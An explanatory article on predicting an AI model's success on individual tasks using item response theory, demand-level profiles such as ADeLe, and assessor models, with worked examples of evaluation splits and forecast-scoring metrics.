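# Predicting whether an AI model will solve a given task: item response theory and task-demand scales

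## From benchmark averages to forecasts about single tasks

Developers usually test an AI model on benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers, and publish the percentage that the model gets right. That percentage is an average over the whole set. A forecast about a single task instead estimates, before the model runs, the probability that it will solve that task. The methods for making these forecasts come mostly from psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures people's abilities through tests. Many of them compare an estimate of what the model can do with an estimate of what the task requires.

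DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, averaged 79.8% on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) point out that this average cannot be used to predict which of two AIME problems the model will solve, because it is the same for both. In their 2025 preprint of the same title, they add that this holds even if one problem is very easy and the other very hard. They also note that the average is a poor guide to the model's performance on other mathematics benchmarks.

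With a good forecast for each task, a company could send the task to the model most likely to solve it, refuse requests the model would probably get wrong when a mistake would be serious, and decide where to use the system. People's own guesses are a poor substitute. Zhou and colleagues collect some of the evidence in the supplement to the *Nature* paper. Nicholas Carlini found that people were only marginally better than chance at predicting how GPT-4 would do. Keyon Vafa and colleagues found that people who have used a large language model (LLM) tend to overestimate how well it will do next, particularly with larger models and high stakes.

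### Items, subject models and the response matrix

An item is one question or problem, which a grader marks pass or fail. The subject model is the AI model whose success we want to predict, and it corresponds to the pupil in a school exam. When several subject models attempt the same items, the results form a response matrix, with one row per model and one column per item. Here is a small example with invented results.

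| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | pass | pass | pass | fail | 75% |
| Model B | pass | pass | fail | fail | 50% |
| Model C | pass | fail | pass | fail | 50% |

Models B and C have the same average, but on items 2 and 3 the right forecast for one is wrong for the other. A leaderboard with only the last column would not show this difference.

The columns show that every model passed item 1 and none passed item 4, so neither item helps to tell the models apart. In *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory*, Lalor, Wu and Yu (2016) object that ordinary accuracy gives every item equal weight, although the informative items are those that some systems pass and others fail.

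### Performance and ability

A benchmark average depends on both the model and the mix of items in the test. Zhou and colleagues call such scores performance. They contrast performance with ability, an estimated property of the model alone, which should stay the same when the mix changes.

One illustration uses Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, a large model from Meta, and about 3,800 items that mainly require knowledge of the natural sciences. Each item has a demand level, a rating from 0 to "5 or above" of how much of that knowledge it requires. The model passes 62% of the items. If the 699 items at level 5 are each repeated five hundred times, its average drops below 40%, although the model is unchanged. Its ability, defined as the demand level at which it has an even chance of passing, stays at 4.3 because copying the level-5 items doesn't change the pass rate at any level.

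Arithmetic guarantees this outcome, because a copy of an item gets the same result as the original. Adding *different* level-5 items, which other people wrote for other purposes, would be a much harder test, and whether the 4.3 would stay the same is an empirical question.

Existing benchmarks already show how far scores can swing with the choice of items. DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B is a smaller model that DeepSeek trained on the output of R1. Zhou and colleagues report its accuracy on four benchmarks, all of which supposedly test reasoning:

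| Benchmark | What it contains | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | grade-school word problems | 90.5% |
| OlymMATH Easy | easier olympiad-style mathematics | 61.8% |
| GPQA | graduate-level science questions | 59.1% |
| OlymMATH Hard | harder olympiad-style mathematics | 13.3% |

The first row alone would suggest that the model reasons well, while the last alone would suggest that it hardly reasons at all. Zhou and colleagues attribute the spread in scores to the test items. They put the model's ability in quantitative reasoning at 4.5. A typical GSM8K item demands about 2 on that dimension, so the model is likely to succeed, while OlymMATH Hard has demands of around 4 and sometimes 5 on several dimensions. GPQA items require less reasoning than those of OlymMATH Easy, yet the model does slightly worse on them. The explanation given is that GPQA also requires a good deal of scientific knowledge.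 Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a plain-language account of the same work, also attributes the gap between the top and bottom scores to the tasks rather than to any change in the model's capability.

Zhou and colleagues also use these numbers to reason about how a change in ability would affect a score. If the model's quantitative ability fell from 4.5 to 3, they argue, its GSM8K score would barely change, since 3 is still well above what those items demand, but a fall to 1 would lower it sharply. They inferred this from the profile and did not alter a model to check it.

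The work does not seem to settle the long-running debate over whether AI can reason, although Cambridge Judge Business School presented it that way in *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026). Differences in demand do explain the disagreement when one side cites easy tests and the other cites hard ones. But some participants use "reasoning" to mean a certain kind of process, and pass rates will not satisfy them.

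### Two ways to put models and tasks on one scale

To compare an ability with an item, a forecaster needs a number for the item, and one source is the response matrix. Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models in which the chance of a pass depends on the subject's ability and on properties of the item, above all its difficulty. The researcher estimates ability and difficulty together, inferring that an item is hard if able models fail it and that a model is able if it passes hard items. Nobody has to read the item or judge why it is hard. However, standard IRT cannot estimate the difficulty of an item that no model has attempted, because its column in the matrix is empty. Zhou and colleagues add that the estimates depend on which models and items went into the matrix. This matters less for human test-takers, because the adult population changes slowly, whereas new generations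 of AI models arrive every few months. Zhou and colleagues cite two studies that applied factor analysis, a related technique, to the scores of different samples of language models only months apart. One found three underlying factors, and the other found a single general factor.

Alternatively, a person or an LLM can rate the item's text using a rubric that describes each level of a demand. In ADeLe, the collection and method that Zhou and colleagues built, GPT-4o applied 18 such rubrics to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. Every item gets a demand profile (its list of demand levels), and every tested model gets an ability profile on the same dimensions. In the preprint's toy example with four dimensions, a model has abilities 1, 2, 4 and 2, and an item demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The forecast is failure because the item demands 4 on the second dimension and the model has only 2. The main attraction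 of this approach is that a rater can apply it to a newly written item. But it depends on someone having picked the right dimensions, and on the ratings tracking what is hard *for a model*, which may differ from what looks hard to a reader.

In 1973 the psychometrician Gerhard Fischer described the linear logistic test model, an extension of IRT that combines elements of both approaches. It treats an item's difficulty as a weighted sum of its demands and estimates the weights from pass-fail records. It can therefore estimate the difficulty of new items if someone has listed their demands. But it gives each test-taker only one overall ability, so it cannot produce a profile of strengths and weaknesses. Zhou and colleagues name it as a particular inspiration for their method.

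### From school examinations to *Nature*

IRT comes from educational testing. Frederic Lord, at the Educational Testing Service in the United States, and the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch did much of the founding work in the mid-twentieth century. IRT is now central to building or scoring exams such as the SAT, GRE and TOEFL.

Lalor and colleagues believed they were the first to apply item response theory (IRT) to natural language processing, in 2016. They studied textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They took 180 sentence pairs in two sets of 90 and recruited about 1,000 online crowd workers to label each set. They then fitted IRT models to the workers' answers and removed items that fitted badly or failed to separate strong workers from weak ones. They used the remaining items as a scale for scoring software. Systems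 with a high percentage of correct answers did not always get a high ability score, because the score also depends on which items a system gets right.

The difficulty estimates in that study describe how hard the items are for people. An ability of 1.2 on such a scale means 1.2 standard deviations above the crowd's average, which makes sense for a person but is a slightly strange way to describe a program. Many later researchers estimated difficulty from the results of AI models instead. Some used IRT to select a small, informative part of a benchmark, so that they could estimate a new model's score on the whole benchmark without running every item. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) is a recent sign that this line of work is still active.

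A different idea came from machine learning. Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed (2022), in *Training on the Test Set*, proposed the assessor, a separate predictor that learns from test results to forecast whether a system will succeed on a new problem. Their title is a joke at the expense of a cardinal rule. Training a model on the questions that will later test it is cheating, but here the model under test learns nothing from them. Only the assessor does. Ordinary practice collects thousands of individual results, averages them and forgets the rest, and the proposal was to treat those results as training data. In their notation an assessor estimates

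$$\hat{R}(r \mid \pi, \mu),$$

the probability of result *r* when a system with profile *π* meets a problem in situation *μ*. They suggested that every deployed AI system should come with an assessor of its own.

Under this definition, an assessor can work from the raw text of a question, a numerical summary of its words or a list of demand levels. In an early follow-up that Zhou and colleagues describe in their supplement, a small language model learned to forecast a larger one's results and predicted nearly half of its failures before the larger model ran. Assessors tend to rely on features that are hard to interpret and that stop working on unfamiliar kinds of task. Demand ratings are meant to address both problems, so Zhou and colleagues trained assessors on them.

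The team posted the preprint in March 2025, and *Nature* published the paper on 1 April 2026 (volume 652, pages 58–67, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*). Its members came from Cambridge, Princeton, the Universitat Politècnica de València and Microsoft Research, among others, and included two researchers from the Educational Testing Service, where Lord had worked. The 15 models they tested were already old when the paper appeared, with the newest dating from the winter of 2024–25. Their ability scores are therefore mostly of historical interest, but other people might reuse the method.

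The method assumes that a claim about a model's capability, such as that it has quantitative reasoning at level 4.5, implies predictions about problems the model has never seen. But accurate forecasts don't guarantee a correct description of the model's capabilities, because an assessor might forecast well from superficial cues. A correct description might also fail to predict individual results, because a model's answers vary from run to run. It also matters how new the tasks are. A problem from a benchmark that played no part in building the forecast is new in a much stronger sense than another AIME problem, which resembles earlier ones.

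## Designing the test: what to hold out and how to score forecasts

To test a forecasting method, a researcher withholds some pass-fail results, uses the method to forecast them and compares the forecasts with the actual results. The difficulty of the test depends on what is withheld. Forecasting a result on an item can be fairly easy if the method already has forty other models' results on that item, but it is much harder if no model has attempted anything similar. Before fitting any forecasting model, researchers should decide which results to withhold, how to score the forecasts and which simple methods they hope to beat. Otherwise it is tempting to choose whichever test gave the best results.

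### What to hold out

| Hidden from the method | What good forecasts would show |
|---|---|
| Single cells of the response matrix | The method can fill gaps when the subject has attempted other items and other models have attempted this one |
| Whole items | It can forecast new questions of a familiar kind |
| Whole tasks | It can forecast new kinds of question from a familiar source |
| Whole benchmarks | It can forecast questions from a new source, with new authors and formats |
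| Subject models | It works for a model that was not available when researchers built it |

The test gets steadily harder as the held-out unit grows from cells to items, tasks and benchmarks. Researchers can also hold out subject models, which removes rows of the matrix instead of columns, and can combine this with any of the other splits.

Hiding single cells of the results matrix suits someone who wants to save money by running a model on only part of a benchmark. Ordinary IRT can predict the hidden cells. But results can look too good if the matrix contains near-copies of the same model, because copying a close relative's result on the same item may be a good forecast. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, note that most of the thousands of models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a popular public source of results,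 are adaptations of a few base models.

When researchers hold out whole items, they usually pick them at random through ten-fold cross-validation. They divide the items into ten parts, train on nine, forecast results on the tenth, and repeat for each part. Zhou and colleagues did this with ADeLe before testing on held-out tasks and benchmarks.

Random splits leak information when items come in families. Suppose a benchmark has ten templates, each with a hundred variants that differ only in names and numbers. The model passes every variant of six templates and fails every variant of the other four. A random split will almost certainly put variants of every template on both sides. A predictor that recognises the templates will then get every forecast right without having learned anything that would help with an eleventh. Deleting exact duplicates does not solve this. The researcher has to keep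 all variants of a template on the same side of the split, and it isn't always obvious what counts as a variant.

Items that share no text can also be nearly indistinguishable to a predictor that receives only their demand ratings. Zhou and colleagues looked for ADeLe items whose ten nearest neighbours had almost the same ratings, and deleted 90% of these items at random. This left 6,179 of the 16,108 items, so roughly two-thirds of the collection must have been redundant in this sense.

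A task is a group of items of one kind, such as date arithmetic, and ADeLe's 20 benchmarks contain 63 tasks. Holding out whole tasks keeps most template families from being split between the training and test sets. The held-out items may still share authors, an answer format and a grader with the training items, so holding out whole benchmarks is a harder test. Even separate benchmarks sometimes share questions. MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, took many of its questions from the older MMLU and added more wrong answers. Training on one and testing on the other would therefore be a poor way to measure performance on new material. In *PredictaBoard*, Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) trained predictors on MMLU-Pro and tested them on BIG-Bench-Hard, a collection of tasks on which earlier language models did badly.

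Krumdick and colleagues tested forecasts for new subject models, using the results of 65 models on 109,564 items from 163 tasks. In each of 20 repetitions, they trained on 55 randomly chosen models and tested on the other ten. After receiving a test model's results on 16 well-chosen items, their best method forecast its average score on 112 other tasks with a mean error below 7 percentage points. Krumdick and colleagues call these tasks held-out, but the 55 training models had attempted them, so the method already had estimates of the items' difficulty. The experiment therefore tests forecasts for new models on known questions, and the error figure is for task averages rather than single items. Choosing the test models at random also mixes old and new ones. Training on older models and testing on newer ones would better show whether a method will work for next year's models.

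Earlier work on shortening benchmarks often had a subtler leak. It estimated a model's full score from a sample of items, then compared the estimate with a score that included the sample. A method tested this way is bound to get a perfect result once it has seen every item. In the same study, Krumdick and colleagues avoid this by setting aside 128 items per task and never giving the method the test models' results on them.

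### Ranking and calibration

Suppose a predictor makes these forecasts for six items, and the subject model then attempts them:

| Forecast chance of a pass | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail | fail |

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the forecasts rank passed items above failed ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen passed item had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting as half. Three passed items and three failed items make nine pairs. The passed item has the higher forecast in all but one pair, where the passed item's forecast is 0.6 and the failed item's is 0.7. The AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random forecasts would have an average AUROC of 0.5.

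AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so they can be badly wrong as probabilities and still score well. Dividing all six forecasts by ten would leave the AUROC at 8/9, even though the highest forecast would then be 9% and the model passed half the items.

Forecasts are calibrated if items pass about as often as predicted, so that about 70% of the items with forecasts near 70% pass, for example. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures departures from this. To compute it, researchers sort the items into groups with similar forecasts, find the gap between the average forecast and the pass rate in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of items in its group. In the example, the four forecasts above 0.5 average 0.75, and three of the four items passed, so the gap is zero. The two lower forecasts average 0.35, and neither item passed, so the gap is 0.35. The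 ECE is therefore 2/6 × 0.35, or about 0.12. Sorting the same items into three groups of two would give 0.22. Six items are far too few for a reliable ECE, but the choice of groups can matter in larger samples too, so researchers should report it.

If the model passes half the items, a predictor that forecasts 0.5 for every item is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. But its AUROC is only 0.5, because it gives the same forecast to the items the model passes and the items it fails.

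The Brier score and log loss are sensitive to both ranking and calibration. Let *f* be the forecast for an item and *y* its outcome, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Over *n* items,

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i-y_i)^2,$$

$$\text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[y_i\ln f_i+(1-y_i)\ln(1-f_i)\right].$$

Lower is better for both. The squared errors in the example are 0.01, 0.04, 0.49, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.09, which average about 0.158. Just over half of the total comes from the failed item forecast at 0.7. Here are all four measures for the three sets of forecasts, with the ECE calculated from two groups split at 0.5.

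| Forecasts | AUROC | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original six | 0.89 | 0.12 | 0.158 | 0.49 |
| Original six, divided by ten | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.428 | 1.32 |
| 0.5 for every item | 0.50 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.69 |

A predictor cannot improve its expected Brier score by exaggerating or by hedging. If the true chance of a pass is *p*, the expected score for a forecast *f* is

$$(f-p)^2+p(1-p),$$

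which is lowest when *f* equals *p*. Log loss has the same property, but it is much higher for confident mistakes. If a predictor forecasts 0.99 and the model fails, the item adds 0.98 to the Brier total, where the maximum is 1, and 4.6 to the log loss total. A forecast of exactly 1 followed by a failure makes the log loss infinite. To avoid numerical trouble of this kind, Krumdick and colleagues keep every probability at least one ten-billionth away from 0 and 1.

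Brier scores are hard to compare between subject models. If a model passes a share *q* of the items and the predictor always forecasts *q*, the Brier score is *q*(1 − *q*). Babbage-002, an old OpenAI model, passed 10.2% of the ADeLe items, so a constant forecast for it would score 0.092. That looks better than the 0.158 in the example, even though the forecast uses no information about individual items. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore also use Winkler's score, a rescaled version that is 0 for a constant forecast of the model's average and 1 for perfect forecasts. For the six original forecasts it is 1 − 0.158/0.25, or about 0.37.

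A study should report both ranking and calibration, because people need them for different decisions. A company that wants staff to check the riskiest tenth of its requests only needs the forecasts in the right order. If it has promised customers an error rate below 5%, it also needs the probabilities to be accurate. A Brier score or log loss is a useful addition, but you can't tell from a single score whether the order or the probabilities are wrong.

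### Baselines to beat

The simplest baseline forecasts the subject model's average score for every item. Zhou and colleagues point out that this is well calibrated only if the new items are like the old ones, and that its AUROC is 0.5, which almost any method can beat.

A tougher baseline is the model's average on the benchmark or task that the item comes from. To handle small samples, Krumdick and colleagues pull this average towards that of other models, as though the new model had already attempted five items and done as well on them as the others. If the others average 60% on a task and the new model has passed both items it has tried, the forecast for its next item is (3 + 2)/(5 + 2), or 71%, instead of 100%.

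This baseline improves quickly as results come in. In the tests on a single task, it missed the AI model's average on the held-out items by 15.2 percentage points after two results and by 4.1 points after 128. A multidimensional IRT model, which gives each subject several abilities, missed by 8.5 and 3.4 points, so its advantage is large only when results are scarce.

If a benchmark is wholly new, the subject has no average on it yet. The forecaster can instead use the subject's average on other benchmarks, or other models' averages on the new benchmark if they exist. Researchers may still want to report the subject's actual average on the new benchmark for comparison, as long as they make clear that nobody could have known it in advance.

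A predictor that uses many ratings should also beat one that uses a single difficulty rating. Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate each ADeLe item's difficulty from 1 to 5, and trained a predictor on that rating alone. On randomly held-out items, it had an average AUROC of 0.729, against 0.838 for the full set of demand ratings. Its ECE was only 0.001, so calibration alone would give no reason to prefer the full set. But a low ECE is easy to achieve with five possible ratings, because the predictor can make only about five different forecasts, and in a random split each will be close to the pass rate of a large group of similar items.

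In a more convincing comparison, their predictor used only three ratings: how unusual the item is, how much work it involves and how hard the answer is to guess. None of these describes a particular skill or field of knowledge, yet the predictor had an AUROC of 0.742, slightly better than the difficulty rating. So an AUROC in the low 0.7s on this collection is weak evidence that a method has captured anything about a model's capabilities.

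### Why pooled benchmarks can mislead

A predictor can get a high AUROC just by telling easy benchmarks from hard ones. Suppose a model passes nine of ten items from an easy benchmark and one of ten from a hard benchmark. The predictor forecasts 0.9 for every item in the easy benchmark and 0.1 for every item in the hard one. Within each benchmark all the forecasts are the same, so the AUROC is 0.5 and the predictor is no better than chance at picking out the items the model will pass.

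Pooling the benchmarks gives ten passed and ten failed items, which make 100 pairs:

- In 81 pairs, the passed item is easy and the failed item is hard, so the forecasts are in the right order.
- In 18 pairs, both items come from the same benchmark, so the forecasts tie and the pairs count as nine.
- In one pair, the passed item is hard and the failed item is easy, so the order is wrong.

The pooled AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90. The forecasts are also perfectly calibrated, so ECE doesn't reveal the problem either. Comparing them with the benchmark-average baseline would reveal it, because that baseline makes exactly the same forecasts.

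Researchers should therefore report AUROC within each benchmark as well as for the whole collection. The main random-split results for ADeLe list one AUROC per subject model for all 20 benchmarks together, so a reader cannot tell how much of that AUROC comes from differences between the benchmarks. Within-benchmark figures can be unreliable because some rest on very few passes or failures. Each benchmark in the example has only nine pairs of a pass and a failure to compare, and if a model passes every item there are none. Researchers should report the number of passes and failures next to each figure.

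The pooled figure is still useful. Telling an easy benchmark from a hard one is an achievement if the method has no results from either, and it may be all a company needs when its requests range from trivial to very hard. But it doesn't help someone who has to choose between two AIME problems.

### The noise ceiling

In that example, the model failed one item in ten on the easy benchmark, but a single run is not enough to tell why. The model may fail the same items every time, in which case a better predictor might have identified them. Or it may have a 90% chance of passing each item, in which case 0.9 was the best possible forecast. The researcher can distinguish these cases by running the model repeatedly and checking whether it fails the same items each time.

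Randomness between runs limits how accurately any method can forecast. Suppose a model has a 0.8 chance of passing each item in half of the test and a 0.2 chance of passing each item in the other half. A predictor that forecast these exact chances would have an AUROC of 0.80 and a Brier score of 0.16, the best it could do without knowing how each run would turn out.

Two runs per item are enough to estimate the lowest achievable Brier score. If the chance of a pass is *p*, the best forecast has an expected Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*), which is half the probability that two independent runs give different results. So if the two runs give different results on 12% of items, the best expected score is about 0.06. With more runs, researchers can also compare each forecast with the item's pass rate, which removes much of the noise.

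Zhou and colleagues list several reasons why ADeLe results are not fully predictable. Models can guess multiple-choice answers or may have memorised the item. Many give different answers to the same item even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness, and reasoning models usually run at a higher temperature. A model can also answer two almost identical phrasings differently, although their demand ratings are the same. The automatic grading and the demand ratings also contain errors.

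Only some of this would appear as disagreement between runs. If the answer key is wrong, for instance, a model that gives the correct answer will be marked wrong every time. Zhou and colleagues argue that errors in grading and rating make their method look less accurate than it is. That seems plausible, but they give no figures from repeated runs in their discussion, so it is hard to say how close their predictors come to the ceiling.

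### Scoring a model and its predictor together

A user may care less about how well a model's success can be predicted than about how much work they can safely give the model. The PredictaBoard benchmark is designed for this purpose and scores each model together with an assessor, which predicts whether the model will succeed. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that scoring the assessor alone would not work, because a model that always fails is perfectly predictable. In their illustration, System A answers 66% of questions correctly and its assessor has a Brier score of 0.132, while System B answers 50% correctly and its assessor scores 0.029. If the user can accept an error rate of at most 10%, System B is better, because its assessor can approve more questions within that limit.

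PredictaBoard compares pairs of a model and a forecaster by rejecting items whose forecast chance of success falls below a threshold. Varying the threshold produces the accuracy-rejection curve, which plots the model's accuracy on the remaining items against the share rejected. The predictably valid region is the largest share of items the user can accept while keeping the error rate below a chosen tolerance.

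For the six forecasts from earlier, accepting every item gives an error rate of 50%. Rejecting the two items with the lowest forecasts leaves one error in four, or 25%. Also rejecting the item at 0.6 raises the rate to one in three, because the model passed that item. Accepting only the top two gives no errors. The predictably valid region is therefore four of the six items at a tolerance of 30%, and two at 20%.

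PredictaBoard does not let assessors use the subject model's answers, although they may use its internal activations as it processes the question. This avoids running the model to answer questions it will probably get wrong, and it prevents a persuasive wrong answer from skewing the assessor's prediction. The first version covers 41 models, including three versions of GPT-4o. Pacchiardi and colleagues paired each model with 12 simple assessors, which take numerical summaries of the question's text as input.

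Most of these 492 pairs did little better or worse than chance on held-out MMLU-Pro items, and only a few reached an AUROC near 0.7. The most accurate model answered 75% of the questions correctly, so at a tolerance of 20% its assessor had to reject only some of the failures. The valid region shrank drastically at 10%, and below 5% it was close to zero for every assessor. This is a poor result for uses where mistakes are dangerous, although the assessors were basic and the models date from 2024 or earlier.

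The regions were smaller on BIG-Bench-Hard, and different pairs ranked highest. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that the best pairs on familiar questions may not generalise best. However, they had no BIG-Bench-Hard results for GPT-4o, which ranked near the top on MMLU-Pro, so the ranking would have changed somewhat anyway.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also looked at the worst forecasts from the pair (which included GPT-4o) with the largest valid region at a tolerance of 20%. The five failures with the highest forecasts were short questions, many of which seemed straightforward. The five passes with the lowest forecasts were very long questions, mostly about law or engineering. They attribute these errors to the subject model and consider the assessor's estimates reasonable. Ten examples are too few to confirm that explanation, and an assessor that relied too heavily on length and subject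 matter would make the same mistakes.

A more accurate subject model can raise the joint score even if the forecasts don't improve. If a model is 96% accurate, a user who tolerates a 5% error rate can accept every item and ignore the assessor. The valid region is then 100%, even if the assessor's AUROC is 0.5. PredictaBoard also reports the assessor's AUROC and Winkler's score, which are better measures of forecast quality.

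## Estimating ability and difficulty from pass-fail records

With item response theory (IRT), a researcher estimates each subject model's ability and each item's difficulty from the response matrix alone. Psychometricians also call their formulas "models," so "logistic model" below means a formula, not an AI system.

### From one parameter to four

The one-parameter logistic model, also known as the Rasch model, gives the probability that subject model *i* passes item *j* as

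$$p_{ij}=\sigma(\theta_i-b_j),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Here θ is the subject's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A subject whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of passing. The chance is 73% if its ability is one unit higher and 27% if it is one unit lower.

The name counts the parameters of the item, and the two-parameter model adds a discrimination, *a*:

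$$p_{ij}=\sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i-b_j)\big).$$

A subject one unit above the difficulty has a 62% chance of passing if *a* is 0.5 and a 95% chance if *a* is 3. An item with high discrimination therefore separates subjects just above its difficulty from those just below it. A pass or fail on an item with low discrimination gives little information about any subject's ability.

On a multiple-choice question, even a hopeless subject sometimes guesses correctly. The three-parameter model allows for this with a floor, *c*:

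$$p_{ij}=c_j+(1-c_j)\,\sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i-b_j)\big).$$

With four options, *c* might be 0.25. A subject whose ability equals the difficulty then has a 62.5% chance of passing, so *b* is no longer the ability at which passing and failing are equally likely. A four-parameter version adds a ceiling, *d*, for items that even the most able subjects sometimes fail.

Adding parameters improves predictions by smaller and smaller amounts. In *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fitted all four versions to the results of 189 language models on 31,554 multiple-choice items, hiding a fifth of the results at a time. The one-parameter model predicted 80.9% of the hidden results correctly, the two-parameter model 81.6%, and the other two 82.3% each. Adding discrimination lowered log loss from 0.444 to 0.391, but then adding the floor lowered it only to 0.384. Fei and colleagues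 note that the floor, or guessing parameter, is usually hard to estimate. Estimating it requires results from subjects far too weak to solve the item.

Their own method reached 84% by using the probability that a language model gives to each answer option. Which wrong answer the model gives the most probability is informative about its ability, but a pass-fail record doesn't include this.

### Several abilities

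With a single ability, a subject that is better at mathematics must also be better at law. Multidimensional IRT gives each subject several abilities instead. In the form that Krumdick and colleagues start from, each item has a loading *k* for each ability, which sets how much that ability counts:

$$p_{ij}=\sigma\big(a_j(k_{j1}\theta_{i1}+k_{j2}\theta_{i2}+\dots-b_j)\big).$$

This is a compensatory model, because strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. That seems right for an item that a subject can solve either by remembering a formula or by deriving it. It seems wrong for a mathematics problem in French, which a subject that knows no French will fail however good its mathematics is. A noncompensatory model treats each ability as a separate hurdle and multiplies the chances of clearing them:

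$$p_{ij}=\sigma(\theta_{i1}-b_{j1})\times\sigma(\theta_{i2}-b_{j2})\times\dots$$

Suppose subject A has abilities of 3 and −1, subject B has 1 and 1, and all difficulties are 0. In a compensatory model with loadings and discrimination of 1, both subjects have a total of 2 and an 88% chance of passing. In the noncompensatory model, A's chance is 0.95 × 0.27, or 26%, while B's is 0.73 × 0.73, or 53%.

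### Fitting step by step

**Likelihood.** Suppose three items have known difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, and a new subject passes the first two and fails the third. For any proposed ability, the one-parameter model gives the probability of these results, which is called the likelihood of that ability.

| Proposed ability | Chance of passing item at −1 | Chance of passing item at 0 | Chance of failing item at 1 | Likelihood |
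|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.23 |

The likelihood is highest at an ability of about 0.80, where the subject's chances of passing the three items (0.86, 0.69 and 0.45) add up to 2, the number of items it passed. Its chance of passing a new item of difficulty 2 is σ(0.80 − 2), or 23%.

In the one-parameter model, only the number of passes affects the ability estimate. A subject that failed the easiest item and passed the other two would also get 0.80. If the items had unequal discriminations, the estimate would depend on which items the subject passed.

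With three results, the ability estimate is very uncertain. Its standard error is about 1.3, and lowering or raising the ability by that much changes the forecast from 23% to 8% or 53%.

When the difficulties are also unknown, the researcher estimates them together with the abilities by maximising the likelihood of the whole matrix, which is the same as minimising the log loss. The software starts from rough guesses and improves them in small steps. For instance, if more subjects fail an item than the current estimates imply, it raises the item's difficulty.

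Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty changes no forecast, because only the differences between ability and difficulty matter. In the two-parameter model, doubling all the abilities and difficulties and halving every discrimination changes no forecast either. The zero point and the unit therefore can't be estimated from the data, so researchers usually give the abilities an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An ability of 1 then means one standard deviation above the average of the AI models in the matrix. In a compensatory model with several abilities, researchers can also rotate the axes and adjust the loadings to match without changing any forecast. A label such as "mathematical ability" therefore depends partly on which axes they chose.

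If the subject had passed all three items, the likelihood would keep rising with ability, so there would be no finite estimate. A prior solves this by specifying how plausible each ability is before any results are seen. With a normal prior that has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the estimated ability of a subject with three passes is 0.93. The estimate for the subject with two passes drops from 0.80 to 0.30, and its predicted chance of passing the item of difficulty 2 drops from 23% to 16%. The prior matters less as results accumulate. For a new subject, Krumdick and colleagues base the prior on the abilities of the models they have already fitted.

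Items that every subject passes or every subject fails have the same problem. Researchers often remove these items before fitting. For the removed items, Krumdick and colleagues forecast that a new subject will get the same result as all the others.

In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Sander Land and Daniel Bikel of the company Writer tested their four-parameter model on a random tenth of the results, which they had left out when fitting it. The model's log loss on these results was 0.271, compared with 0.339 for predicting each item's average pass rate and 0.427 for predicting the overall pass rate. Its forecasts were also well calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.012. The fit was worst in the parts of the benchmarks where Land and Bikel suspected the most errors in the answer key.

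### Placing a new subject on the scale

Once the item parameters are known, a researcher can hold them fixed and estimate only the ability of a new subject. Some items help with this more than others. In the two-parameter model, the Fisher information of an item measures how much its result is expected to narrow down the ability:

$$I=a^2p(1-p).$$

An item provides the most information about a subject's ability when the subject has an even chance of passing it. For a subject with an ability of 0.80 and items with a discrimination of 1, an item of difficulty 0.8 provides 0.25 units of information, one of difficulty 2 provides 0.18, and one of difficulty 4 provides 0.04. The subject will almost certainly fail the last item, so the researcher would learn little by running it.

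In adaptive testing, the researcher repeatedly runs the item that is most informative at the current ability estimate, then updates the estimate. The estimate's standard error is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information. If every item has a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty equal to the model's ability, the standard error reaches 0.5 after 16 items and 0.25 after 64. Items with a discrimination of 2 provide four times as much information, so the standard error reaches 0.5 after only four.

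When there are several abilities to estimate, the researcher also has to decide which to measure most precisely. Krumdick and colleagues choose the item that should most reduce the uncertainty of the forecasts they want to make.

### How well this predicts other benchmarks

Krumdick and colleagues argue that a general benchmarking method should be judged by how efficiently it lets people predict results on tasks the subject has not attempted. To compare methods by this standard, they built the Wide-scale Item Level Dataset (WILD), the collection of 65 models and 163 tasks described in the previous section. Its items come from 27 benchmarks, and every model attempted every item. The main analysis leaves out reasoning models.

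Their best method gives each subject three abilities. They let one of these affect every item because a single factor accounted for almost 70% of the variation in the results.

The target tasks were "unseen" only by the test models, since the training models had attempted every item in them. The method also used the known parameters of the target items to choose which items to give the test models.

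The average error on these tasks fell from below 7 percentage points after 16 items to below 6 after 128. Part of that error is unavoidable. If a model's long-run pass rate on a task is 50%, its score on a sample of 128 items will differ from 50% by about 3.5 points on average.

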